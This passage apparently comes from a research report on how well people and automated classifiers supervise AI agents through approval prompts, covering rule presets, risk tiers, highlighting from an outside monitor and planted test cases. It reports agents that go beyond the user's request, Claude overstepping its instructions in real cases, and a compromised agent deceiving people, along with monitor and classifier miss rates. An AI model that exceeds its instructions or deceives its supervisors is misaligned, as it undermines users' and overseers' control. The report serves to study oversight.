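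| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People made fewer mistakes when the prompt gave them more information, which supports the view that a prompt's content matters as well as the reader's attention. It is less certain that arranging the facts better helps. After adjustment, the last two displays differed by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each display.

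These volunteers also met forbidden requests far more often than a real supervisor would. If the owner behaved like the volunteers with the best display for all 12,500 prompts in the year, the owner would stop about 1.9 of the 2.5 misleading prompts, but would also refuse about 1,770 legitimate ones and spend about 115 hours deciding. In practice, the owner would probably become less suspicious long before the year ended.

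Little direct evidence shows whether people notice when an agent's own display is deliberately false. Tang's participants faced manipulative websites, Microsoft's faced an agent's ordinary mistakes, and Anthropic's testers saw an accurate description of a dangerous command. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li (not the Li behind WeaveBench) in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. The studies with 12, 22 or 36 participants are too small to give precise rates, and most of the larger ones involved programmers or simulated tasks.

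### Remedies for inattention

Asking people for approval less often may help with habituation, but Yan's results suggest that it is not enough. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test supports asking less often, and a system like Weng's mediator, which marked 87.0% of ordinary commands as uninspectable, would clearly ask too often. In one version of Yan's study, however, an AI model approved eight harmless actions itself and left the other ten to people, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. People approved 46.1% of those seven, compared with 40.3% when they had to answer all 18 prompts. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, so habituation had little time to develop.

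Yan also let some participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with asking every time. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead did so automatically, so the rules themselves were not the main reason fewer were blocked. A rule saves attention only if it decides without asking the person, as "never" does, but people had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of what the assistant asked.

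Risk tiers go further by matching the level of review to the harm an action could do. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, while an AI classifier checks riskier actions and can block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's narration, so the narration can't influence its decision.

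Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, compared with the testers' 13.6%. An earlier version missed 17% of a harder set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, but the gap between auto mode and the testers is large enough to take seriously. For routine coding, an automatic reviewer is probably a better safeguard than a tired person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The results are for typed commands, which are easier to interpret than clicks.

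For the few actions that still need a person, the prompt could highlight what differs from the usual case. The bank's message might read, "This account number is different from the one you paid last month." The owner would understand the change more easily without having to remember the old number. None of these studies tested such a comparison, and the closest evidence is mixed. Hossain's statement of combined effects may have reduced mistakes, but Microsoft's checklist raised confidence in wrong answers.

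The source of the highlighting may explain part of that difference. Microsoft's ticks were based on the agent's account, while Hossain's design uses facts from a monitor outside the agent. In a separate test, that monitor detected 89.2% of violations. A supervisor who gets used to highlighted warnings may assume that a prompt without one is safe, so highlighting could make the 10.8% that the monitor missed harder to catch.

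Planted test cases are false or dangerous prompts that the system inserts on purpose and never carries out. A firm that planted a few could measure whether its staff catch 5% or 50% of them, which it could not learn from how confident the staff are. It is less clear whether planted cases also keep people alert. In Dissanayake's study, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a visible failure may make people more attentive only briefly.

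Feedback may have a longer effect. Participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first half of the study and 51.4% in the second, after they had seen their results. Their checks were better aimed but no more frequent. Practice could also explain the improvement.

If the owner's system planted one false prompt in every hundred, the owner would see 125 planted prompts a year, or 50 for each false prompt that wasn't planted. The owner might learn to recognise the planted ones and still miss the others. Planted prompts would also have to contain something the owner could check, such as a changed account number. Otherwise the owner would learn only that reading carefully doesn't help.
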